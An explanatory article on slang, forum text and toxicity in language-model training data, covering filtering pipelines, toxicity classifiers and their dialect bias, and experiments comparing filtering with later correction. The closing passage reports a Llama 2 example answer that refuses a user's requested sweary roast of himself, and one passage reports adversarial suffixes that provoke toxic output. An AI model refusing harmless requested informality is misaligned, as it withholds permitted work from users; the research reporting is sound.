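# Slang, forums and informal registers in language-model training data: unwanted behaviour, toxicity filters and later correction

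## What informal text is and how a language model learns from it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from large collections of text. Some of that text is informal, including forum threads, comment sections, social-media posts, slang dictionaries and meme sites. A model trained on it picks up current vocabulary and the way people talk to each other, but can also pick up their insults and group norms. Some developers filter out such text before training. Others keep it and correct the model afterwards, or label or rewrite the text. Some researchers, mostly those who study dialect, distrust the filters themselves because they misclassify dialect as harmful.

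The difficulty is older than today's models. Around 2011, Eric Brown, a research scientist at IBM, tried to teach slang to Watson, the computer that beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He gave it the Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can submit a definition. According to Lev-Ram's (2013) Fortune article, *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'*, Watson could not tell polite language from profanity, and in tests it used the word "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher. Brown's team of 35 built a filter against swearing and deleted the dictionary from Watson's memory. Lev-Ram reports that Watson picked up bad habits from Wikipedia too. Because the team applied both remedies, it is unclear whether either would have been enough alone. Unlike a modern language model, Watson searched stored documents for candidate answers and scored them, so the episode is weak evidence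 about how a current model would respond to the same source.

Urban Dictionary is an extreme case of a slang source, meaning a site or corpus made largely of informal language. *A Study of Slang Representation Methods* (2022) reports that it has over two million entries and attributes its "noisy and opinionated entries" to its voting system and low bar for new content. *Emo, Love, and God* (2017), a study of every entry from December 1999 to July 2016, reproduces a definition of "selfie" as "The beginning of the end of intelligent civilization". A reader gets the joke, but a program that takes the entry at face value learns an attitude to selfies without learning what a selfie is. Researchers have still found small parts of the site useful. *Slangvolution* (2022), a study of how slang changes meaning, cut about 3.5 million definitions down to 488,010 entries and used a sample of 100,000 to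 fine-tune (further train) an existing model.

### Register, dialect, slang and toxicity

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as a how-to guide, a news report or a forum discussion. The same person writes differently in a job application and in a thread about football. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) take the idea from corpus linguistics, where Douglas Biber found that register is among the most important predictors of how language varies.

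A dialect belongs to a community of speakers and has its own grammar and vocabulary. African American English (AAE), which some papers call African American Language, is a rule-governed dialect that many African Americans use. In AAE, "She be working Saturdays" means that she regularly works on Saturdays, because the uninflected "be" marks a habit. "She working" means that she is working now. A dialect is neither a register nor slang, since people use AAE in sermons and lectures as well as in chat.

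*How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) defines slang as informal words and phrases that are common in conversation, avoided in formal writing, and often used to show who belongs to a group and to exclude outsiders.

Toxicity means rude, hateful or threatening language. In practice, it means whatever a given classifier or group of raters scores as toxic, and much of the later dispute is about the difference between the definition and the scores.

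Slang, profanity and hatefulness can easily occur separately. "Congrats bestie, you ate that presentation up" is slang and entirely kind. "Holy shit, the dog has learned to open the fridge" contains profanity but harms nobody. "The committee regrets to conclude that persons of that faith are unfit for citizenship" contains no slang or profanity and is formal enough for a government report, but it is the only hateful sentence of the three. A filter based on a word list would let it through and flag the sentence about the dog.

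### The stages of training

Modern models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it, add more questions, or produce a sarcastic reply, since all of these follow questions on the web. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

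*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes each stage of training. The pretraining mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. A shorter "midtraining" stage used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text and practice tasks, and the next stage used long documents. In post-training, the model first imitated example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and finally received rewards for good outputs (reinforcement learning). Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9.

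Informal text can enter at more than one of these points. Most of it comes from the web pages used in pretraining and is largely unsorted. But the developers of *Olmo 3* also chose Reddit-derived material for midtraining, a late stage in which each token has more influence on the model. A set called "Reddit To Flashcards" makes up 5.9% of the midtraining mix.

### Why tone follows context

Pretraining penalises a language model according to how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next, with no separate reward or penalty for rudeness. Suppose that people reply rudely a fraction q of the time after a certain kind of context, and the model gives a rude reply probability p. If we treat the reply as a single choice, the average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. The best predictor therefore gives rude replies the same probability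 as their frequency in the text for each kind of context.

It also pays to keep contexts apart. Take some invented numbers: the model reads 5% of contexts as forum-like, where 20% of replies are rude, and the other 95% as something else, where 0.5% are. Overall the share of rude replies is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 1.5%.

A model that predicted 1.5% everywhere would match the overall rate, but its average penalty on this choice would be about 0.077 (in natural-log units). Predicting 20% in forum-like contexts and 0.5% elsewhere would reduce the penalty to about 0.055. Training therefore pushes the model to use any cue that helps separate the two kinds of context, such as spelling, slang, missing capitals or a username at the start of a line.

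The same cues then work on prompts. If a user writes in slang, and the slang raises the forum-like reading from 5% to 60%, the expected share of rude replies becomes

0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.005 ≈ 12%.

That is an eightfold rise, though the model is unchanged and the prompt contains no rude words. A real model can interpret a context in far more than two ways, and nobody can look up its equivalent of the 60%. Still, the calculation helps show where each remedy acts. Removing rude threads before training is meant to lower the 20%. Labelling them gives the model a clearer cue than slang for when to expect rudeness, which should weaken the association between slang and insults. Post-training is meant to make the assistant's own replies polite whatever the prompt looks like. An average over all contexts can mislead, because forum-like contexts are only one in twenty here but produce about two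 thirds of the rude replies.

### How much informal text the open corpora hold

Commercial developers rarely publish what they train on, so the figures come from open corpora, most of them built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a small classifier, trained on labels from a large language model, to sort a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens into 24 page formats. They then checked how the mix changes under two popular quality filters, which keep the pages that score highest on some measure of good text. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages by educational value, and the DCLM filter scores them by similarity to a reference set.

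| Format (share of tokens) | Cleaned corpus | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

Forums of both kinds thus make up about 9% of the corpus. The two filters move the share of comment sections in opposite directions, and *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes another large web corpus, gives a likely reason. The DCLM filter's reference set comes partly from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so a "quality" filter can rate informal text highly.

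Token totals from Myntti and colleagues give a similar share for the English part of another web corpus, HPLT version 2. Interactive discussion, meaning mostly forums, accounts for 314 billion of roughly 2,849 billion tokens across nine main registers, or 11%. That figure is approximate because a page can carry several register labels or none. Both counts put forum text at around a tenth, despite using different corpora and labelling schemes, and I would not read the figure more precisely than that. The same team also trained models on single registers, and the discussion model performed worse than those trained on instructions or opinion.

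That tenth also covers more than slang. It includes all of a forum thread about database errors but excludes a chatty blog. Comments below a news story count as news if the story is the most prominent part of the page. Social media has no category of its own. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections with discussion forums because their labelling model had low confidence in distinguishing the two.

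Less is known about the registers of web text in languages other than English. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages and reports that narrative text, mainly news, tends to be the most common register. In the larger European languages, text written to sell something is as common or more common. Some teams gather informal text on purpose. *Testimole-Conversational* (2026) offers almost 30 billion words of Italian from web forums and Usenet, an older network of discussion groups. Its largest single forum source is a site about computer hardware. In an experiment on how to mix data for *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026), researchers began pretraining models of at most 530 million parameters on five sources in equal parts. One of the five was Reddit, which makes up far less than a fifth of the web.

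The particular sites in the training data are harder to establish. The best-studied corpus is C4, a filtered snapshot of Common Crawl that Google released. Its 25 largest sites are mostly patent databases, Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific journals, and none is a forum or slang dictionary. In April 2023 The Washington Post analysed the 15 million websites in C4, including offensive ones, and Willison (2023) pointed readers to the newspaper's tool for looking up any address. Tietze (2023), in *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset*, used it to find a hobby forum on note-taking at rank 106,350, with 190,000 tokens, compared with 71,000 for his own blog. Most informal text enters the training data this way, from a very large number of small communities that nobody picked.

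Reddit has also influenced training data indirectly. According to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The users' taste therefore shaped the corpus even where it contains none of their own words.

Researchers are known to have used Urban Dictionary deliberately, as in *Slangvolution*, but outsiders usually cannot determine whether a given commercial chatbot was trained on it or on a given meme site. The sources of dialect are almost as hard to identify. *Data Caricatures* (2025) traced the AAE texts in C4 to their web addresses and could match only 5% of them to a list of popular sites. Most of the matched texts came from entertainment sites, such as hip hop lyrics sites, and many of the rest came from social media and forums. If the other 95% are at all similar, a filter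 aimed at forums or lyrics will also remove dialect.

### How researchers measure toxicity

For most of the past decade, the standard tool has been the Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments, but model developers soon found other uses for it. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used it to help grade their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

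Jigsaw will shut down the Perspective API after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and is the best guide to what its scores mean.

Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity requires that a comment be rude or unreasonable and that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. The instructions to the people who labelled the training examples required only one of the two. Jigsaw normalised the resulting model's score against a test set that was half toxic and half not, and Hartmann and colleagues interpret the score as the model's confidence that a comment is toxic under that even split. It does not measure severity or the share of readers who would object. If the score were a perfect probability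 for an even mix, a comment at 0.7, a common cut-off, would have a 70% chance of being toxic in that mix, but only about a 3% chance in a stream where 1.5% of comments are toxic.

The tool also scores each text without information about who is speaking to whom, and uses only the first 501 characters. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it scored benign sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. In another known error, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The tool also flags African American English as toxic too often.

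The worst problem for comparisons over time is that Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model without version numbers. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by a net 49%. A similar rescoring changed the ranking of the 37 models in a well-known benchmark. Toxicity figures from different years can therefore be compared reliably only if all the texts were scored at the same time. Hartmann and colleagues also object to using Perspective both to filter training data and to evaluate the finished model, because the evaluation cannot detect the filter's mistakes.

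Language models can continue the same prompt differently each time, so a single toxicity score per prompt is not very informative. In RealToxicityPrompts (2020), Gehman and colleagues had each model continue every prompt 25 times and reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

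Both measures describe the worst of many tries, and readers can easily mistake them for the rate of toxic replies. If every reply had an independent 1.5% chance of being toxic, toxicity probability over 25 tries would be about 31%. It would be about 16% if the same 1.5% average came from the mixture above, where 5% of prompts draw toxic replies 20% of the time and the rest do so 0.5% of the time. Two models with the same average rate of toxic replies can therefore differ by a factor of two on this measure, depending on whether those replies are spread across prompts or concentrated in a few. The number of tries matters as much, so a figure from 25 samples can't be compared with one from 10.

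Perspective has successors, but none fully replaces it. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and reflects the definition of toxicity used there. Newer tools such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input, so whoever writes the policy defines what counts as toxic.

Human rating is the remaining option, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend it where possible. Several people judge whether each output is rude, hateful or threatening, and the researchers take the majority or average rating. The raters' backgrounds, beliefs and instructions all affect the result in contested cases, so a human score should be reported with that information. Human rating is also slow and expensive when the behaviour is rare. Raters would have to read roughly 7,700 replies from each model to distinguish, with conventional statistical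 confidence, one that is rude 1.5% of the time from one that is rude 1% of the time.

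## The case for removing toxic and informal text before training

The main argument for removing toxic and informal text is that a model pretrained on fewer rude replies should produce fewer of them. The strongest version of this argument is that a model cannot imitate text that was not in its training data.

Supporters of removal also distrust post-training as an alternative, because it starts with a model that has already learned the insults and may teach the model to withhold them without erasing them. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) describes such training as "reactive" and warns that toxic associations can survive it and resurface, in ordinary use or under prompts designed to provoke them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) accepts that later methods suppress toxic output somewhat, but argues that they can hardly stop a model from acquiring toxic knowledge. Filtering may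 also cost less, since a developer can filter a corpus once and train many models on it, whereas preference training needs many human judgements, which biased or hostile raters can corrupt.

People who argue for filtering want to remove toxic text, and few of them want to remove informal text for its own sake. Informal text tends to be removed too because simple filters rely on features the two share, such as swear words and forum addresses. The case for filtering therefore depends on how accurately filters identify harmful text, how much removing it changes a model's behaviour, and what else the filters remove.

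### How a filtering pipeline works

A typical pipeline applies fast checks first and slower ones to the text that remains. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple rules about particular web addresses or explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

A list of banned web addresses drops whole sites before any program reads their pages. The developers of the Falcon models built such a list semi-automatically. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, but excluded links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit's communities). Address lists take almost no computing power to run, but they cannot separate a vicious thread from a helpful one on the same site. They also miss any site that nobody has thought to list, which could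 easily include a small hobby forum.

The next step is usually a word blocklist. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested two of them on pages from an August 2024 crawl of the web, using only text that mentions a person with a Wikipedia page. The first was the list used to filter C4. Its five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", so it mainly catches pornography, though it probably also catches some mentions of men named Dick. The second came from a database of hate speech, and its top matches were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". It catches some racism and misogyny, but also many ordinary mentions of marriage. The C4 list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women but 2.3% of those of Western men, partly because the occupation it removed most often among these women was pornographic actor.

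A toxicity classifier gives each text a score, and the developer removes everything above a chosen threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared three classifiers that developers have used on real corpora, with a threshold of 0.8 for the two that output probabilities. The Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, an open tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier from the OLMo project flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged almost every sentence that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those that the OLMo classifier flagged. Two developers who both report "toxicity filtering" may therefore have removed largely different text.

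The threshold matters as much as the classifier. At 0.8, each of these classifiers removed less than 1% of the mentions in the sample. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered C4 with Perspective at much lower thresholds. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05 kept 22%. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, so even at 0.2, Perspective rated at least 96% of the removed documents as more likely harmless than toxic.

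Quality filters, which come last in many pipelines, can raise the proportion of toxic text in a corpus, although developers sometimes expect them to remove it as a side effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two small quality filters. The first compared pages with Wikipedia and kept 85% of all sentences, but 90.5% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful (their text gives 93.5%). The second used OpenWebText as its model of good writing and kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, which increased the flagged share of the corpus by about a quarter. This need not hold for every quality filter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* notes that filters for educational content are associated with lower toxicity.

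### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English-language models chosen from six public leaderboards to find out which methods developers use. They sorted the methods into eight strategies, and some models combine several.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
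| Document seeding | Picks pages by a simple rule, such as upvoted Reddit links | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Keeps pages that resemble a reference set | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a model scores as harmful | Gemma, OLMo |
| Rules | Removes text that matches a word list or similar rule | T5, Falcon |
| Web-address list | Removes listed sites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Has people choose sites or label examples | BLOOM, LaMDA |
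| Safety policy | Applies the company's own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, the reports mention no strategy for handling harmful text. Openness has also declined. The oldest models had no filter for harm. After academic criticism in 2021, developers of a second generation published their filtering methods and often their data. Most of the recent reports give the subject a sentence or two. Gemma's, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without naming them. Unusually, Llama 3's developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

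The survey stops at models from 2024, and the leading developers have not become much more specific about their filtering since. In the system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), the report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI said that it combined its Moderation API with safety classifiers to help prevent the use of "harmful or sensitive content". The card for GPT-5.6 (2026) does not mention the Moderation API, and OpenAI says there that the classifiers help "prevent or reduce" such content. The only example in both cards is explicit material such as sexual content involving a minor, which is far more serious than rude forum posts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes its filtering as "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification".

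The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had offered only very brief descriptions in their model cards. The AI Accountability Lab published a count in August 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

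OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the text came partly from Common Crawl, that "community and general-interest sites" were among the main sources, and that OpenAI filtered the crawled material for quality and safety. The company says it may use keyword rules, matching against known files, and classifiers to remove illegal content, but it gives no thresholds. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has one sentence on removing illegal content and nothing on toxicity or slang. This is partly because the form for these summaries covers illegal content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and insults and slang are seldom illegal. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic filtering experiment in more detail, but that experiment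 removed information about weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the leading developers remove text that is merely rude, or how much slang they remove with it.

### Where GPT-2's toxic text came from

The best-documented case of toxic training data comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which used Perspective to score GPT-2's training corpus and OpenWebText, its open replica. Documents that scored 0.5 or more were counted as toxic, and they made up 4.3% of GPT-2's corpus and 2.1% of the replica.

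RealToxicityPrompts used archives of Reddit posts to trace where users had shared the pages in OpenWebText. At least 212,000 of the dataset's roughly 8 million documents came from links posted in subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined, and these were substantially more toxic than the rest. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared in r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared in r/WhiteRights. The documents were the linked pages, such as news articles, without the Reddit comments about them, so the finding is better evidence of what certain communities read than of how people write on forums.

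The evidence supports removal to some extent, because blocking a short list of communities would have removed a concentrated source of toxic pages. But OpenAI had already applied such a list, and its corpus still had twice the replica's rate of toxic text. The comparison is rough because the two corpora cover different periods, but the list clearly left a lot of toxic text in place. Models can also produce toxic text without being trained on forums. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on books, reached high toxicity scores in fewer tries than GPT-2 when writing without a prompt, and Gehman and colleagues suggest that the books were the reason.

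Tracing documents cannot show that they caused the model's behaviour. To test for causation, Gehman and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 further training on about 150,000 documents. Without a prompt, the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 tries fell from 0.33 to 0.09 after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 0.93 after training on toxic ones. This is good evidence that data changes tone. Blocking the model from writing words on a blocklist lowered the probability only to 0.27. With toxic prompts, however, further training on non-toxic documents lowered it only from 0.88 to 0.59. Gehman and colleagues asked whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text, and people who favour removal cite that doubt as a reason to filter before training.

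### Training on filtered text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models of 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, then measured toxicity probability with the same prompts.

| Training text | Share of documents | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
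| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

On non-toxic prompts, the strictest filter cut the figure by more than half. If every continuation were equally likely to be toxic, the chance per continuation would have fallen from about 2.3% to 0.7%. The mildest filter achieved more than half of that improvement while removing 15% of the documents.

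The evidence is against the strong form of the argument, that removing toxic text before training prevents toxic output. A model trained only on documents with toxicity scores of 0.05 or less still produced at least one toxic continuation for 41% of toxic prompts. Some insults may have passed the filter inside long, mostly harmless documents, and a model can also form an insult from ordinary words or imitate the prompt.

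Filtering the model's output during generation reduced toxicity more than training on any of the filtered corpora. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model generate up to four continuations, scored each for toxicity with a separate classifier, and returned the first that scored under 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. This reduced the probability of toxicity to 0.01 without a prompt, 0.31 on toxic prompts and 0.05 on non-toxic ones. When they combined this method with the strictest training filter, the probabilities were 0.01, 0.08 and 0.01 respectively, so filtering the data still helped on toxic prompts.

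All these figures come from Perspective, which was also used to select the training data. Welbl and colleagues therefore collected human ratings of 300 continuations per method, with at least three raters for each. The average human ratings also showed that the methods worked, but among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic than the scores suggested. This gap was larger for stronger interventions, and after strong filtering, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as toxic were false positives. Of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Once a filter has removed the obvious insults, a falling score may only mean that the model mentions certain people less often.

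The filters also made the model worse at predicting text. The strictest filter raised the model's loss (the average prediction penalty) to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third the size. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose most on toxic documents, by 34%, but it also rose by 7% on the least toxic ones. Human raters still found the output about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

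Filtering raised the loss more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in what Welbl and colleagues call White Aligned English. The unfiltered model already predicted AAE tweets poorly, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 for White Aligned English. It predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about female actors.

When the tweets were used as prompts, Perspective classified the strictly filtered model's continuations as toxic more often after AAE tweets (0.22) than after the others (0.14). Human raters scored the average toxicity of its continuations at 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for the others, which is no real difference in a sample of 100 each. The evidence points to a dialect problem in the classifier, which a developer relying on it would have mistaken for a problem in the model's replies.

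### Removing toxic sentences or just removing text

Filtering shrinks a corpus as well as changing its tone, so an experiment on filtering needs a control for size. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) includes one, on a very small scale. Its corpus of 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard and read, includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Two classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of the marked sentences and judged the vast majority to be truly toxic.

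One experiment compared a model trained without the sentences marked as toxic with a model trained without an equal number of harmless ones. Both became slightly worse at language tests, by about the same amount. Only the first became substantially less biased, so the removal of toxic text explains the drop in bias better than the loss of text in general does.

"Bias" in this finding means a preference for stereotyped sentences over matching alternatives, which is weak evidence of whether a model insults people. Trhlik and colleagues used a model that fills in gaps in a text and does not hold conversations. They report the result as curves and report no repeat runs with different random seeds, though they did repeat a separate experiment on gender balance that way. They present these models as a cheap way to pick out promising methods to test on larger models.

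### Filters against other remedies

Coalson and colleagues compared filters directly with later correction. They trained four small models, with 160 million to about a billion parameters, from scratch on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. A word filter removed training examples that contained a banned word, and a classifier filter removed those that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify. Clean text replaced the removed examples, so the amount of text stayed the same.

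Two of the rival methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reward-augmented decoding (RAD), come after pretraining. DPO was also part of Olmo 3's post-training. RAD leaves the model unchanged but uses a second model to steer each token away from toxic choices, which slows text generation.

IF-Guide, their own method, acts during training. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a given completion would change if a piece of training text counted slightly more:

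influence = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the training text, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise that loss fastest. ∇f is the gradient of the completion's log-probability, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the loss. Coalson and colleagues calculate each training token's influence on a set of toxic completions and subtract its influence on harmless ones, because otherwise common words such as "the" score highly. They then select the most influential tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus, and change the training objective to

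loss = −Σ log p(other tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens), with λ = 1.

Training still includes the toxic passages, but it penalises the model for predicting the selected tokens.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.848 | 0.335 | 0.509 |
| Word filter | 0.637 | 0.260 | 0.498 |
| Classifier filter | 0.513 | 0.201 | 0.491 |
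| DPO | 0.692 | 0.174 | 0.544 |
| RAD | 0.254 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| IF-Guide | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.464 |

The classifier filter beat the word filter throughout. It also beat DPO in each of the four models when all prompts were combined, which is the best evidence here for removing text before training. The comparison favours the filter, though, because Detoxify both selected its training text and graded the outputs. When Coalson and colleagues regraded this model's outputs with a classifier for subtler toxicity, such as stereotyping, the filter and DPO were practically equal. RAD beat both filters easily.

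IF-Guide had the lowest toxicity on toxic prompts, but it keeps the toxic text, so its result doesn't directly support removal. Coalson and colleagues had first tried removal, using ordinary influence scores to find the most harmful training examples and retraining a small model without them. Removing up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting text. They concluded that a model can still learn from whatever toxic text remains, and used penalties instead. IF-Guide also made models worse at predicting text. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 18.7 to 22.2 for the Pythia model in the table, and from 17.8 to 23.0 for a Llama model of similar size.

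Coalson and colleagues also looked inside the Pythia model for signs that later correction only hides what a model has learned. They examined the next-word prediction at each layer on 426 prompts where the original model was about to write a toxic word. In both the original and the DPO model, toxic words gained probability from about the tenth layer. The two models diverged only in the last three layers, where DPO lowered the final probability from 0.16 to 0.13. In the IF-Guide model, the probability of toxic words never exceeded 0.004. In a separate test of a 410-million-parameter model, nonsense suffixes chosen to provoke toxic output succeeded 39% to 43% of the time against the original and DPO versions, and 22% against the IF-Guide version.

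Coalson and colleagues infer that IF-Guide works at least partly by suppressing toxicity the model has learned, because toxicity probability rose to 1.0 when they pushed the model's activations backwards along a "toxicity direction". When applied as further training to already pretrained models, the method reduced toxicity by comparable factors with almost no loss of fluency, using about a tenth of the original training compute. In this experiment, the choice of which tokens to penalise seems to have mattered more than whether the penalty was applied during pretraining or afterwards.

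### From small models to current ones

These experiments used models of at most 2.8 billion parameters and measured toxicity by having them continue fragments of web text, mostly for 20 tokens. An assistant that answers users' questions has been through far more correction than the DPO stage in the IF-Guide comparison. None of the experiments compared the replies of two assistants, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text, after giving both a full modern post-training. So they don't show how much filtering would add to an assistant that is already polite.

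Filtering would also probably leave enough toxic text for a large model to learn from. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 respectively. If 0.6% of 10 trillion tokens were toxic, as in C4, that would be 60 billion tokens. A filter that caught 95% of them would leave 3 billion, three times the entire corpus that Coalson and colleagues used. They expect the loss of fluency to shrink with more training data, although in their tests it was greater in the larger models.

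More recent work on tampering gives another reason for doubt. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model and that later training does not easily undo this, but that filtering does not seem to give lasting protection against toxicity. One explanation it discusses is that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier results in which models that saw less toxic text in pretraining became worse at recognising it.

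## The case for keeping the text and correcting the model afterwards

The main argument for keeping the text is that filtering may make a model harder to correct if it makes the model worse at recognising toxic language. Supporters accept that a base model trained on insults will write more of them, but they care about how the finished assistant behaves. They expect correction to work better on a model that represents toxicity distinctly, because a developer can then detect it and reduce it without changing much else.

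Correcting the model after pretraining suits the way companies release models, since few people use base models directly. Later training also clearly has some effect. In PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual test of toxic output, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) found that instruction-tuned and preference-tuned models were less toxic than base models, and that the choice of preference-training algorithm made no significant difference. But this doesn't show whether toxic text in pretraining made the tuning easier. To test that, researchers need to vary the pretraining text and keep everything else constant.

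### Meta's reasons in 2023 and its practice since

Meta chose not to scrub toxic text from the training data for its Llama 2 models, although it excluded some sites with a lot of personal information (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). It wanted the base model to be useful for more tasks, including detecting hate speech, and worried that heavy scrubbing could accidentally erase some demographic groups from the data. DeepMind had earlier found that filtered models did especially badly on tweets in African American English, which supports that worry.

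Touvron and colleagues' remaining reason is that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe, but they give no figures with this claim. They report that a few thousand demonstrations of safe answers were enough for Llama 2's chat version to start generalising, after which they switched to reinforcement learning from human preferences. Without an otherwise identical model trained on filtered text, nobody can say how many more or fewer demonstrations Llama 2 would have needed after filtering.

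There was little toxic text to keep. A classifier gave a score of 0.5 or more to about 0.2% of the English documents in a 10% sample of the corpus. It scored each line separately and averaged the results, which hides short bursts of abuse. A forum page with five lines at 0.9 and 95 lines at 0.02 would average 0.064 and count as clean.

The Llama 2 base models did not score better than rival models on toxicity, and Touvron and colleagues suspected that light filtering of the training data was the reason. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, between 21% and 26% of the models' outputs were toxic, depending on model size. The Falcon models, whose developers filtered their data by web address and by rule, scored 15% at 7 billion parameters but 23% at 40 billion. Because the scores vary so much within one family, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of filtering. Touvron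 and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy the base models without substantial safety tuning.

Correction can also remove harmless informality. One example answer that Meta's annotators wrote for Llama 2 declines a user's request for a brutal, sweary roast of himself and adds that "using vulgar language or intentionally hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable". A model trained on such examples may become polite by refusing a register the user asked for, much as a word filter discards the cheerful sentence about the dog and the fridge.

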